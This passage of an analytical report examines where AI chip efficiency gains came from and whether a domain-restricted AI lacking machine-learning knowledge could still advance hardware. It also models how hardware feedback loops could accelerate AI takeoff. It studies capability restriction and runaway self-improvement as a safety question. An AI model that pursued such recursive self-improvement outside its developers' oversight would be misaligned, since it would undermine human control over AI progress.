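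| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of progress | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | 40% | neural networks still work after heavy rounding |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | most of the work is matrix multiplication |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | physics and materials |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | neural networks still work with half their weights set to zero |

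The 2012 chips used 32-bit **number formats** because Nvidia had designed them for graphics and scientific computing. Ten years later its chips could use 8 bits. A circuit multiplies by combining every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits in each cuts the energy to about a quarter. In the older manufacturing process that Dally uses for comparison, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 0.2 for two 8-bit ones.

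Number formats may have contributed less than Dally estimates. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the bits doubles a chip's speed, which gives a factor of only 4 for the same change. If that is closer to the truth, formats and sparsity together account for 30% of the progress instead of 50%, and other design improvements make up the difference.

**Complex instructions** save energy because the chip prepares once for many calculations. Preparation, which means fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its numbers, uses about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition uses 1.5. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications and additions. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules and the preparation still uses 30, so each multiplication and addition now takes 2.2 picojoules instead of 31.5. To think of this instruction,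 a designer has to know that the programs consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which anyone can find out by measuring them. Dally (2026), in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, considers matrix instructions useful for almost any program.

Exploiting **sparsity** required more knowledge of neural networks. In 2015 Dally and a colleague showed that they could remove most of a network's connections without losing accuracy. Chips handle irregular patterns of zeros badly, and Dally spent the next four or five years on designs that mostly failed. Nvidia settled on a fixed pattern, in which at least two of every four weights (the network's adjustable numbers) are zero. The developer then retrains the network so that the remaining weights compensate for the missing ones. The 4,000 trillion operations per second include the multiplications by zero that the chip skips, so a network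 that hasn't been pruned and retrained this way runs at only half that speed.

Without number formats and sparsity, the gain would have been 31-fold instead of 1,000-fold, or 1.4-fold a year instead of twofold. Better manufacturing alone would have given 1.1-fold a year. By this measure, a designer who knew nothing about neural networks would have achieved a much smaller gain.

*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the account to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which can use 4-bit numbers. Peak speed rose 5,000-fold in 12 years. Number formats now contribute a factor of 32, manufacturing a factor of 3, and joining two pieces of silicon into one chip a factor of 2. Formats and sparsity still account for 49% of the speedup. Because the chips also draw about four times as much power, Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold. In the compute formula, that would raise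 E, the peak FLOP per joule, 1.8-fold a year if developers move to each simpler format as it arrives.

### The roofline model

Peak speed matters only if data reach the arithmetic units in time. Engineers describe a program by its *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The *roofline model* then gives the highest speed the program can reach on a given chip:

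**speed = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)**

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move. A program's maximum speed rises with its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte moved, until it reaches the chip's peak speed. It reaches that peak when intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and move 3.4 × 10^12 bytes per second, so a program needs an intensity of 294 FLOP per byte to reach peak speed. A program with a lower intensity leaves some of the arithmetic units idle.

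*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts the corner for an ordinary processor at about 20 FLOP per byte. The corner is much higher for accelerators because their arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

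Running a language model involves some work limited by arithmetic speed and some limited by memory bandwidth. During *prefill*, the model processes all the tokens in the prompt together and uses each weight many times. During *decode*, it generates its answer one token at a time and has to read every weight again for each token.

Take a model with 30 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 60 GB in total, running on one H100. Each token needs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Leaving out the data that the model stores about each conversation, the times are:

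| Task | FLOP per byte | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write one token for one user | 1 | 0.06 ms | 17.6 ms |
| Write one token for each of 32 users | 32 | 1.9 ms | 17.6 ms |
| Read a prompt of 2,000 tokens | 2,000 | 120 ms | 17.6 ms |

With one user, the chip generates about 57 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units work 0.3% of the time. Doubling their speed would add almost nothing, but doubling the memory bandwidth would double the output. That gain appears in the compute formula as a rise in utilisation, u. Serving 32 users together raises utilisation to 11%, because the chip reads the weights once for all of them. When the chip is reading the prompt, faster arithmetic speeds up the work, but faster memory does not.

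Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate that two large open models, each serving 32 users, have intensities of about 42 and 90 FLOP per byte, still well below what accelerators need to stay busy.

### A chip designed around language models

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is the best recent test of whether insight into AI workloads produces a better design. *Meet Jalapeño* (Hertz, 2026) reports that OpenAI led the architecture, drawing on usage patterns from ChatGPT and its other products, and that Broadcom turned the design into silicon.

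OpenAI designed the chip for both prefill and decode, and tried to keep data close to the circuits that use them. Shan and colleagues write that the cores and memory are divided into slices, and each slice of cores has quick access to its own slice of memory. A separate network combines results from different slices. This design avoids much of the delay caused by a GPU's more complicated memory system. The chip can also multiply small matrices efficiently, whereas some rivals need large ones to keep their circuits busy.

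OpenAI decided against building separate chips for prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the response) because the balance between the two keeps changing, and a fixed mix of chips would leave some idle.

In August 2026 OpenAI published results for three open models. The comparison systems used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the power figures are the chips' official ratings.

| Model | Work per watt at peak output | Time to complete a request |
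|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.9 times as much | 1.7 times shorter |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 times as much | 3.6 times shorter |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5 times as much | 3.4 times shorter |

Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full set. They note that the test uses single requests with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, which are easier to handle than long sessions with AI agents. They also consider the comparison with Blackwell somewhat unfair, because Jalapeño uses a newer generation of memory. Nvidia's Rubin has the same kind of memory, and Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in the early results available in August.

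Assuming the server overheads used earlier, a site could do 23% to 37% more work if its chips did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt. This gain equals two to three months of growth in the world's AI computing capacity, but it applies only to running models.

It is hard to say how much of the advantage came from knowing about language models. Jalapeño has 15.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth at a rating of 700 watts, while the Blackwell chip in the GPT-OSS comparison has 8 TB/s at 1,200 watts. Jalapeño therefore has 3.3 times as much bandwidth per watt, and an engineer with the roofline model and a few measurements would have known to aim for that. The chip is also not specialised for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's engineers got it to run the video game *Doom*, and within two months they had the three models in the tests running well, although those models were not part of the original production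 plan.

### Handing over the workload as a specification

A one-sentence description of a calculation can guide a chip's design without mentioning neural networks. Suppose an engineer receives the request "multiply a list of 8,192 numbers by an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix, with 4 bits per number, thousands of times per second". The matrix takes up 34 million bytes and the multiplication takes 134 million operations, or about 4 operations per byte. From this low ratio, the engineer can tell that the chip needs memory bandwidth more than arithmetic.

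Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, use a similar description for whole language models:

**time per token = max(time for arithmetic, time for memory) + time spent waiting for other chips**

The only inputs Davies and colleagues needed were the number of operations, the number of bytes and the number of times the chips have to synchronise. From these, they estimated that a fourfold increase in bandwidth would make a large model write about three times as fast. They also found that chips must synchronise within about a microsecond, or the extra bandwidth is wasted. A domain-restricted AI could do the same calculation.

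Google's researchers have gone further and let software choose the design. Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, describe a system called PRIME, which chooses ten features of an accelerator, such as the number of processing units and the size of each memory. There are 452 million combinations, and most of them don't work. PRIME proceeds as follows:

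1. It starts from a record of past simulations, with at most 8,000 working designs, all of them slow, and many failed ones.
2. A neural network learns to predict a design's speed. Its training makes it pessimistic about designs unlike those in the record, because an optimistic error would mislead the search.
3. A search program looks for the designs with the best predicted speed.
4. A simulator tests the top 256, and PRIME keeps the best.

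Across nine neural networks, PRIME's designs were on average 2.46 times as fast as the best in the record and 1.54 times as fast as those from the best method that ran new simulations as it searched. The second average is misleading because nearly all of the advantage came from two speech recognition networks, for which PRIME's designs were about six times as fast. On the other seven, the average advantage was 4%.

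PRIME needs little information about the programs a chip will run. When it designs a chip for several networks, it describes each with six numbers: how many operations of each of three types it contains, the size of its weights, the size of its instructions and the total number of calculations. In four tests on networks for which it had no simulation data, its designs were on average 1.26 times as fast as those from a search that could simulate the new networks. The gain was again uneven, with PRIME's designs far ahead in two tests and within 2% of the search's designs in the other two.

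*A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2021) describes FAST, a system that searches a much larger space. The team included Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip. FAST chooses the chip's circuits and memories together with the order in which software runs the calculations. It tries 5,000 designs and scores each one with a simulator.

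Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting designs with Google's TPU v3, adjusted to the same manufacturing process so that better transistors could not explain the difference. Designs for a single neural network averaged 3.7 times as much work per watt of rated power as the TPU v3, and one design for five networks did 2.4 times as much. If accelerators in a data centre improved by 2.4 times and the rest of the server stayed the same, the site could do 50% more work. Today's chips probably already have some of that gain, since the TPU v3 is several generations old.

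The search found a remedy for a bottleneck in EfficientNet-B7, an image recognition network. One type of operation made up 5% of the network's arithmetic but took 65% of its running time, because it filled only a small part of the TPU's large multiplication units. FAST replaced these units with smaller ones and enlarged the on-chip memory from 32 to 128 MB. The software could then keep more intermediate results on the chip, which raised the arithmetic intensity from 63 to 383 FLOP per byte. Performance per watt rose 3.9-fold without any change to the number formats.

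PRIME and FAST provide good evidence that a search can improve an accelerator without understanding the programs that run on it, but this evidence has clear limits. Google tested both only in simulation, on networks much smaller than today's language models. Zhang and colleagues also studied the bottlenecks themselves before deciding which designs FAST could consider. That took skill, though mostly in measuring where a program spends its time. The specification must also be complete. On long texts, BERT, an older language model, spends most of its time on operations that the TPU v3 runs inefficiently, and a list of only its largest matrices would omit some of them.

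### What a specification leaves out

The largest gain in Nvidia's history came from accepting slightly wrong answers, which a specification normally doesn't allow. Equivalence checks made OpenAI's circuit edits safe by rejecting any that changed the circuit's answers, so they would also reject a circuit that rounded 32-bit numbers to 4 bits.

Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, shows how much of AI chip design requires machine learning knowledge. If a network's weights range from −0.8 to 0.8, 16 evenly spaced values covering that range are 0.107 apart. But most weights are close to zero. If the designer limits the range to −0.2 to 0.2 and rounds weights outside it to the nearest end, the values are only 0.027 apart. The common weights are then four times as precise, as if each number had two more bits, but a few rare weights have large errors.

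An AI could use ordinary calculus to find the best cut-off from a chart of how often each value occurs. Dally gives a formula that balances the two kinds of error. But the chart doesn't show whether the network still answers questions correctly after the change. Nvidia's researchers can test that by running the network instead of deriving it from theory. A developer could automate this test and give a restricted AI only the score, as FAST receives only a simulator's score. The AI could then discover low-precision formats by trial and error.

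Ma and Patterson suggest another shortcut of this kind. When a message from another chip arrives late, the system could use an old or made-up result instead of waiting, if the model's answers remain good enough. A physicist might well think of this, since engineers tolerate lost data in video calls, but would need the same kind of test to know whether the shortcut was acceptable.

Forecasting is harder to replace with a specification, because a specification describes today's programs and a chip whose design starts now will run the programs of several years from now. Dally warns against specialising too much, citing DeepSeek V3, whose new form of attention would not have suited hardware built for the old one. A switch to *diffusion*, which produces all the tokens together and then refines them, would be a larger change. Ma and Patterson expect diffusion to need more arithmetic rather than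 more bandwidth, so a chip built for decode would have the wrong balance of the two.

Someone has to judge how likely such changes are, and a restricted AI could not do it. It could, however, hedge by designing for a wide range of programs. In FAST's results, this reduced efficiency only slightly. On the same five networks, separate designs averaged 2.8 times the TPU's work per watt, compared with 2.4 times for the shared design.

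### Which gains survive

The results of past research on number formats are public. Jalapeño uses MXFP, a published family of formats, and Nvidia has published papers on the methods behind NVFP4. A later designer needs only the layout of the bits. In NVFP4, for example, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, for a total of 4.5 bits per number. Withholding machine learning knowledge from an AI therefore does not remove the gains from existing formats.

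| Gain | Designer told nothing about the workload | Designer given a specification |
|---|---|---|
| Better manufacturing | yes | yes |
| Matrix instructions | possibly, from scientific computing | yes |
| Existing low-precision formats | no | yes |
| Circuits for sparsity | no | yes, if others retrain the networks |
| New formats | no | only with scores from tests on real networks |
| Better memory and wiring | partly | yes |

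A designer who knew nothing about the workload could count on only the 13% of past progress that came from manufacturing. Knowing that the programs consist of matrix multiplication would raise this to 50%. With a specification that included modern number formats and sparsity, the designer could count on nearly all of it, but that specification would depend on research by people who understood neural networks.

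Preparing instructions now adds only about 11% to the energy of Nvidia's matrix arithmetic, so eliminating it would save at most a tenth of the total. Dally believes number formats can go well below 4 bits and expects several more doublings in performance, but he gives few details because of unreleased products. Those gains would be hard for a restricted AI to find.

Reducing the energy used to move data is a better opportunity. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, while multiplying it takes 3.7. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator, memory and data movement used about half of the energy. If an AI halved that share in a data centre chip with the same proportions, E would rise by about 18%, equivalent to five weeks of growth in training compute. Shorter wires, stacked memory and better circuits could all contribute, and none requires knowledge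 of machine learning.

Most chip design work is also ordinary engineering. Dally says a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. He once built a chip for comparing DNA sequences and says an engineer could write its central calculation in an afternoon. The hard part was everything around that calculation, such as the memory system and the on-chip network. An AI that did only this ordinary engineering could still bring an accelerator to market much sooner.

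The closed-route view is therefore right about how the industry made its largest gains, but wrong that a designer needs the same knowledge of machine learning to build on them. The view is strongest for new number formats and for chips designed in anticipation of new kinds of models.

### An experiment

The pair of AI models proposed earlier for redesigning small processors, one of them trained without any text or code about machine learning, could also measure how much this knowledge is worth in accelerator design. Both would get the same limits on area and power, the same manufacturing process and the same simulator. A search program like FAST's, which knows nothing about either physics or neural networks, would provide a baseline. The test would have three parts:

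1. **Fixed specification.** Each AI receives a list of operations, with their sizes, order and number formats, and designs a chip to run them on as little energy as possible.
2. **Free choice of format.** Each AI may change the formats. An automatic test runs real neural networks with the new ones and returns only an error score.
3. **New models.** A year later, the researchers simulate the finished designs on neural networks that did not exist when the AIs made them.

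If the two AIs do equally well in the first part, a specification can adequately replace machine learning knowledge in ordinary chip design. A gap in the second part would show how much it helps to know in advance what neural networks tolerate, and a further gap in the third would show how much forecasting helps. A 10% difference in the chip's work per joule would change a data centre's compute by about 5%.

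The researchers should also ask the restricted AI what it thinks the chips are for, to find out whether it has learned about neural networks from the specifications and scores.

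## How hardware gains compound in models of AI takeoff

Most of the hardware gains described so far do not compound. A better layout or cooling plant saves a few per cent once. Such gains would matter much more if each better chip also helped AI find the next improvement sooner. Researchers study this feedback with models of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from doing some human work to surpassing people at nearly all of it. The models suggest that chip research could speed itself up once AI does enough of it, though probably more slowly than software research would.

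### The growth equation

Takeoff models usually describe hardware research with an equation like this one:

**g = θ × L^a × H^(−b)**

- **H** is the quality of hardware, for example the FLOP that a dollar buys.
- **g** is the growth rate of H. A rate of 35% a year, compounding continuously, doubles H every two years.
- **L** is research labour, whether it comes from people or AI.
- **θ** is a constant that sets the overall pace.
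- **a** measures how much extra labour speeds up progress.
- **b** measures how much harder progress becomes as hardware improves.

The returns to research are r = a/b. Each doubling of the hardware level H makes the next doubling harder, so research input L has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep H growing at the same rate. That means 15% more research if r = 5, and four times as much if r = 0.5.

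Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed budget. When a dollar buys twice as many FLOP, the budget pays for twice as many copies of the AI. L is then proportional to H, so L = kH for some constant k, and the equation becomes:

**g = θ × k^a × H^(a − b)**

If a is larger than b, then r is above 1 and g rises as hardware improves, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, hardware improves at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows down. The AI does not need machine learning knowledge for this, because the loop only requires its owners to run more copies. If they also use the extra compute to train a more capable successor, L grows faster than H, and progress can accelerate even with r somewhat below 1.

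The table shows one case with r above 1 and one with r below 1, both with a = 1 and a first doubling that takes two years. Each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before when r = 2 (b = 0.5), and twice as long when r = 0.5 (b = 2). The last column adds a one-year delay for manufacturing new designs. Research continues during the delay, using chips designed a year earlier.

| Doubling of H | r = 0.5 | r = 2 | r = 2, one-year delay |
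|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 2nd | 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 3rd | 8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4th | 16 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 5th | 32 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 62 | about 6 | about 8 |

At a constant pace of one doubling every two years, a 32-fold gain would take ten years and a thousandfold gain would take 20. With r = 2, the thousandfold gain would take under seven years, or about 11 with the delay. Without the delay, the equation for r = 2 makes H infinite after 6.8 years, which is a sign that it leaves something out. Growth still accelerates with the delay, but H stays finite.

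These cases assume that AI does all of the research. If AI does a tenth of it and people do the rest, doubling the number of AI copies adds only 10% to L. Even with r = 5, that is less than the 15% needed, so progress slows unless companies hire more people. If AI does a fifth of the research, doubling the copies adds 20%, and progress speeds up. AI's share is probably still small, since the circuit edits described earlier changed parts of chips that people had designed.

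### Davidson's 2023 framework

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) built this loop into a model of the whole economy. Its central assumption is that the effective compute used to train an AI determines which tasks it can do. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe the hardware loop, in which better AI automates more tasks, this speeds up hardware progress and makes compute cheaper, and cheaper compute leads to better AI. Parallel loops run through software and investment.

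Davidson measures automation by the share of human cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. His best guess is that going from 20% of tasks to all of them takes about four orders of magnitude more effective compute, though he would not be surprised by one or eight. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that the transition would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

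The *Takeoff speeds report* first estimates how fast hardware could improve through human investment alone. Real spending on hardware research had recently grown by about 5% a year, and FLOP per dollar by about 25%. Davidson expects governments and companies to increase this spending by about 17% a year once they grasp what advanced AI is worth. He expects FLOP per dollar to eventually grow by up to 88% a year, or 2.4-fold. Both pairs of growth rates imply an r of about 5.

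Davidson also expects the speed-up to take many years, because in the growth equation progress accelerates only as research effort outpaces the rising difficulty. With r = 5, the growth rate of FLOP per dollar would rise from 25% to about 42% after five years of faster spending, and to about 59% after ten. A sudden increase in spending on chip research therefore has a delayed effect, even before counting any delays in manufacturing.

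Davidson estimates that in the long run, spending on compute will grow by 22% a year after an initial rush, FLOP per dollar by up to 88% and algorithms by 31%. Better hardware would then supply 62% of the growth in effective compute. He calls his numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and his figure for algorithms now looks much too low. Ho's best guess, which is also very uncertain, is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. That is a continuous rate of 230%, which would cut hardware's share to 26%.

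### GATE and the software-only models

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in AI affects the economy and how the economy in turn funds more AI. It uses the same growth equation, with research spending in place of labour. In the simulated loop, AI raises economic output, some of the extra output pays for chip research, and better chips make AI more capable. A user who thinks human researchers will remain the bottleneck can lower the parameter equivalent to *a*, so that each extra dollar buys less progress.

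In *GATE*, a better algorithm improves every chip already installed, but a better chip design helps only once companies have bought the new chips. How much this difference matters for the slow-route view depends on how fast they are buying. *GATE* assumes that about 30% of compute wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If total capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as it does now, chips less than a year old make up about 79% of it. A design that makes all new chips 10% better then raises total compute by about 8% within a year. If capacity grew only 1.25-fold a year, the same design would add about 4%.

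In the *GATE* model, the cost of expanding compute rises more than quadratically with the rate at which compute grows. *GATE* justifies this by the difficulty of scaling up specialised equipment and the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a chip factory. But the model applies the penalty to added compute instead of added chips, so if the same factory starts making chips that are twice as good, the improvement is penalised as a faster expansion. In a very fast expansion with a cost exponent of 3, doubling FLOP per dollar would add only 26% more new compute for the same money. The model therefore probably understates the gains from better chip designs.

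Later models mostly leave hardware out. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds compute fixed and simulates AI that improves only software. Two of its main parameters are how much AI speeds up software research at first and whether progress then accelerates or slows down.

A domain-restricted AI would improve hardware while leaving algorithms to people. Nobody appears to have published a simulation of that case. A user of *GATE* could set the returns to software research close to zero, but this would stop people as well as the AI from improving algorithms.

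### Five doublings and Moore's law

The best-known evidence that chip research is getting harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that sustaining Moore's law, the observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The 18-fold rise in research effort implies high returns to research, although it sounds like strong evidence against an accelerating loop. Effort doubled 4.2 times, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same four decades or so. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. Davidson and colleagues similarly say that FLOP per dollar has doubled about five times for each doubling of research input.

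The growing research effort was a burden because chip companies had to find and train more engineers, and better chips did not produce them. If AI did the research, each doubling of FLOP per dollar would double the number of AI researchers that a fixed budget could run, while the next doubling would need only 15% more researchers than the last. Bloom and colleagues' data support a slowdown only if something other than AI labour limits the research.

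### Experiments as a bottleneck

Experiments could be that limit. The historical figure counts all research inputs, including laboratories, test wafers and machine time, which cheaper AI does not multiply. A fuller version of the equation gives experiments their own term, K:

**g = θ × L^a × K^c × H^(−b)**

In the past L and K grew together, so the figure of 5 measures (a + c)/b. If AI multiplies only the labour, the relevant returns are a/b. When labour accounts for 40% of the combined effect, r falls from 5 to 2, the accelerating case in the table. At 20% it falls to 1, and at 10% to 0.5, the slowing case. So whether the loop accelerates depends on whether labour accounts for more than a fifth of the combined effect on chip progress, which is hard to estimate from historical data because both inputs rose together.

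Davidson and colleagues accept that returns are lower when only cognitive work is counted, and that they fall as technology nears physical limits. They still think each doubling of input would probably yield more than one doubling of output, and give about 65% odds that the chip-technology loop would accelerate by itself. For this estimate, they assume that AI has automated all the cognitive work of hardware researchers at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and they set aside obstacles such as regulation.

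Even the fuller equation may overestimate progress, because it lets labour make up for missing experiments without limit. A million AI researchers sharing one etching machine would soon run out of useful thinking to do. In the *Takeoff speeds report*'s economic model, by contrast, infinite cognitive labour would raise economic output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology were held fixed.

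If chip research had the same limit, its pace could at most quadruple until companies built more laboratories. At four times the current pace, hardware that now improves 1.4-fold a year would improve 3.8-fold, an enormous change but not a runaway one. Better simulations could raise the limit by replacing some experiments.

Automating the cognitive work will also be hard. Davidson and colleagues expect it to happen later for chips than for software, partly because chip engineers pass on much of their specialised knowledge in person and mostly work outside AI companies. Many tests have to take place in the physical world, so an AI gets slower feedback on its ideas. A domain-restricted AI would face these obstacles and could not rely on its own software research to become capable enough to overcome them.

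### What remains without the software loop

Davidson and colleagues estimate the odds and room for improvement for each of their three feedback loops. Their estimates show roughly what a successful restriction would remove. The first column combines software with chip technology, and the other two show what each hardware loop could do alone.

| | Software and chip technology | Chip technology alone | Chip production alone |
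|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of accelerating | about 75% | about 65% | about 80% |
| Room for growth in effective compute | about 18 orders of magnitude | about 6 | about 5, using energy captured on Earth |
| Main delays | months to train a model, longer for chips | many months | years to build factories |

Removing the software loop lowers the odds of acceleration only from 75% to 65%, but it reduces the room for growth from 18 orders of magnitude to six. Davidson and colleagues estimate that those six are equivalent to about two capability jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This assumes that increases in effective compute keep improving capability as much as they have recently.

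The restriction should also slow early progress. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to come first and produce the more capable AI that then automates chip research. Without that loop, AI has to reach the same level through human work on algorithms and purchases of more compute. The 65% is therefore the chance that progress accelerates after AI reaches a threshold, which a restricted AI would reach later. The closest of their scenarios is a gradual one, in which progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes very fast.

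Chip production could add to this, since an AI that knows engineering could design robots and factories without knowing how AI models learn. This loop is the most likely of the three to accelerate because robots that can build robots and factories double their own numbers. If twice as many robots build twice as much, any improvement in their design makes the loop accelerate, unless raw materials run short. But the loop requires advanced robots that can build and run factories, and Davidson and colleagues expect it to be the last of the three to arrive.

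These estimates describe a world in which no AI works on algorithms, so they do not apply if only one developer restricts its AI.

### Physical limits

Davidson and colleagues think only about two of the six orders of magnitude of gains in chip technology are available within the current way of making chips. The rest would require new technology that approaches Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information (about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature). *Reversible computing*, which avoids erasing information, could in principle allow further gains.

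Two orders of magnitude is not much room for a loop that is supposed to accelerate. At the usual 1.4-fold a year, energy efficiency would use it up in about 14 years. *GATE* builds in such limits by multiplying the growth rate by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as hardware approaches its maximum:

**Λ = (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H₀)**

H₀ is hardware quality today and H_max is the highest possible. When hardware has improved by half the orders of magnitude between them, progress is half as fast as it would otherwise be.

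With this factor applied to the accelerating case above (r = 2, with no delay), the peak pace of progress depends heavily on how far away the limit is. With two orders of magnitude of room for improvement, progress would peak at only 1.6 times its initial pace, after a roughly 14-fold improvement. With six, it would peak at 53 times the initial pace. The acceleration might therefore be barely noticeable in practice unless researchers find a successor to current chips. That is a problem in physics and materials, so a domain-restricted AI could make its most valuable contribution there.

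Estimates differ on how much more energy-efficient current chip technology can become. *GATE* uses a theoretical maximum of 4 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for today's type of transistor circuit. That is about 2,900 times (3.5 orders of magnitude) the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision, though the gap would be smaller at lower precision.

Heat from computers could eventually limit computing on Earth. *GATE* sets this ceiling at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year by assuming that the most efficient possible chips use 1% of the solar energy that reaches the planet. The AI chips sold by 2025 could do roughly 5 × 10^29 FLOP a year at full speed. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach the ceiling in about 17 years.

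### Delays differ between kinds of research

The delay varies widely between kinds of hardware improvement, which a single figure doesn't show. Davidson and colleagues note that a factory can often start making a new chip design at once, while an improved lithography machine has to be built and installed before it can be used. Basic materials science can take far longer. The earlier examples fit this pattern. OpenAI's Jalapeño took more than a year to go from finished design to installation, and hafnium dioxide took about eight years to go from promising tests to commercial chips.

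An eight-year delay would interrupt the feedback loop, because research would keep getting harder while no better chips arrived to help with it. In the accelerating case with r = 2, if all the gains came from materials and the research force stayed the same size until the first gains arrived, hardware would improve only 4.7-fold in eight years, compared with 16-fold if it doubled steadily every two years.

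Davidson and colleagues think chip design and lithography contribute more to progress than basic materials science does, so they don't expect the slowest kind of research to determine the overall pace. They also expect AI to speed up the work with short delays first, and the resulting progress to shorten the longer delays. This is plausible for a broad system that can choose where to work. A restricted AI that specialised in materials would be confined to the slowest research, while the work of one that designed circuits from human specifications could reach data centres within a year or two.

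Improvements in circuit design take effect soonest, but current technology leaves limited room for them. New kinds of transistor could allow several more orders of magnitude of improvement, but they would take years to affect the AI that discovered them. The hardware loop could therefore speed up for a while, slow down near the limits of current chips, and speed up again later.

### The pace of software progress

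Even an accelerating hardware loop would at first produce gains more slowly than ordinary progress in algorithms. In the example with a one-year delay, a thousandfold gain takes about 11 years. Algorithms would give the same gain in three years at Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, or in ten years at twofold, the low end of his range.

Software progress may also be speeding up. According to an analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling seven times as fast in February 2026. By that measure, by the time a chip designed to run the models of early 2026 reaches data centres, software could have changed as much as it used to in most of a decade.

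It is unclear how much of this change came from better algorithms. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. If so, two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused compute would have produced gains at the same time. In support, gw cites Greg Brockman's remark that a model from around March 2026 was the result of two years of research. That model and GPT-6.2 were about five or six months apart, which is long enough for a training run at the largest scale. Outsiders usually estimate that such a run takes three to four months.

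If gw is right, part of the acceleration came from chips that OpenAI already had, and the rest may be a one-time catch-up. thezvi quotes a METR staff member who instead thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. thezvi also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for this. That could distort the earlier part of the curve, but the change came almost two years before the bend.

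A second company, Anthropic, has now published its pretraining losses, which also fall over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan notes that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, so it can understate how quickly software is improving.

Fast software progress makes a restricted AI's own contribution harder to notice. If algorithms improve tenfold in a year and chips improve by an extra 10%, that extra 10% adds about as much as 15 days of algorithmic progress.

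### If AI research is short of compute

The comparison changes if software progress depends on compute. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which uses a lot of compute. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) identify compute-heavy experiments and the months needed to train each new model as possible bottlenecks for AI that improves its own software. They conclude that workarounds might still allow a runaway loop of self-improvement, but they do not claim that compute stops mattering.

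Where experiments are the bottleneck, better chips let developers both train larger models and find better algorithms sooner. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates by Epoch AI that each doubling of research input produces 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of software efficiency, depending on the area of AI. If compute were the only research input that mattered and better chips permanently increased it by 10%, software would eventually be 8% to 40% more efficient than otherwise (1.1^0.8 to 1.1^3.5). Combined with the 10% increase in compute itself, this would raise effective compute by 19% to 54%.

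This is an upper limit, because researchers' ideas and time matter too. If compute counted for half of the research input, the software gain would be 4% to 18%. Either way, the compute formula understates the value of better hardware, since it counts only the direct gain. This strengthens the open-route view in particular, because a restricted AI that never studies a learning algorithm could still speed up the people and unrestricted AI systems that do.

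The same bottleneck makes hardware more important to the software loop. Forethought's simulation holds compute for experiments constant, so AI has to keep finding better algorithms with the same machines. If that became too difficult, a software-only explosion would stall until better chips, or more of them, arrived. A restricted AI working on chips could then end the stall.

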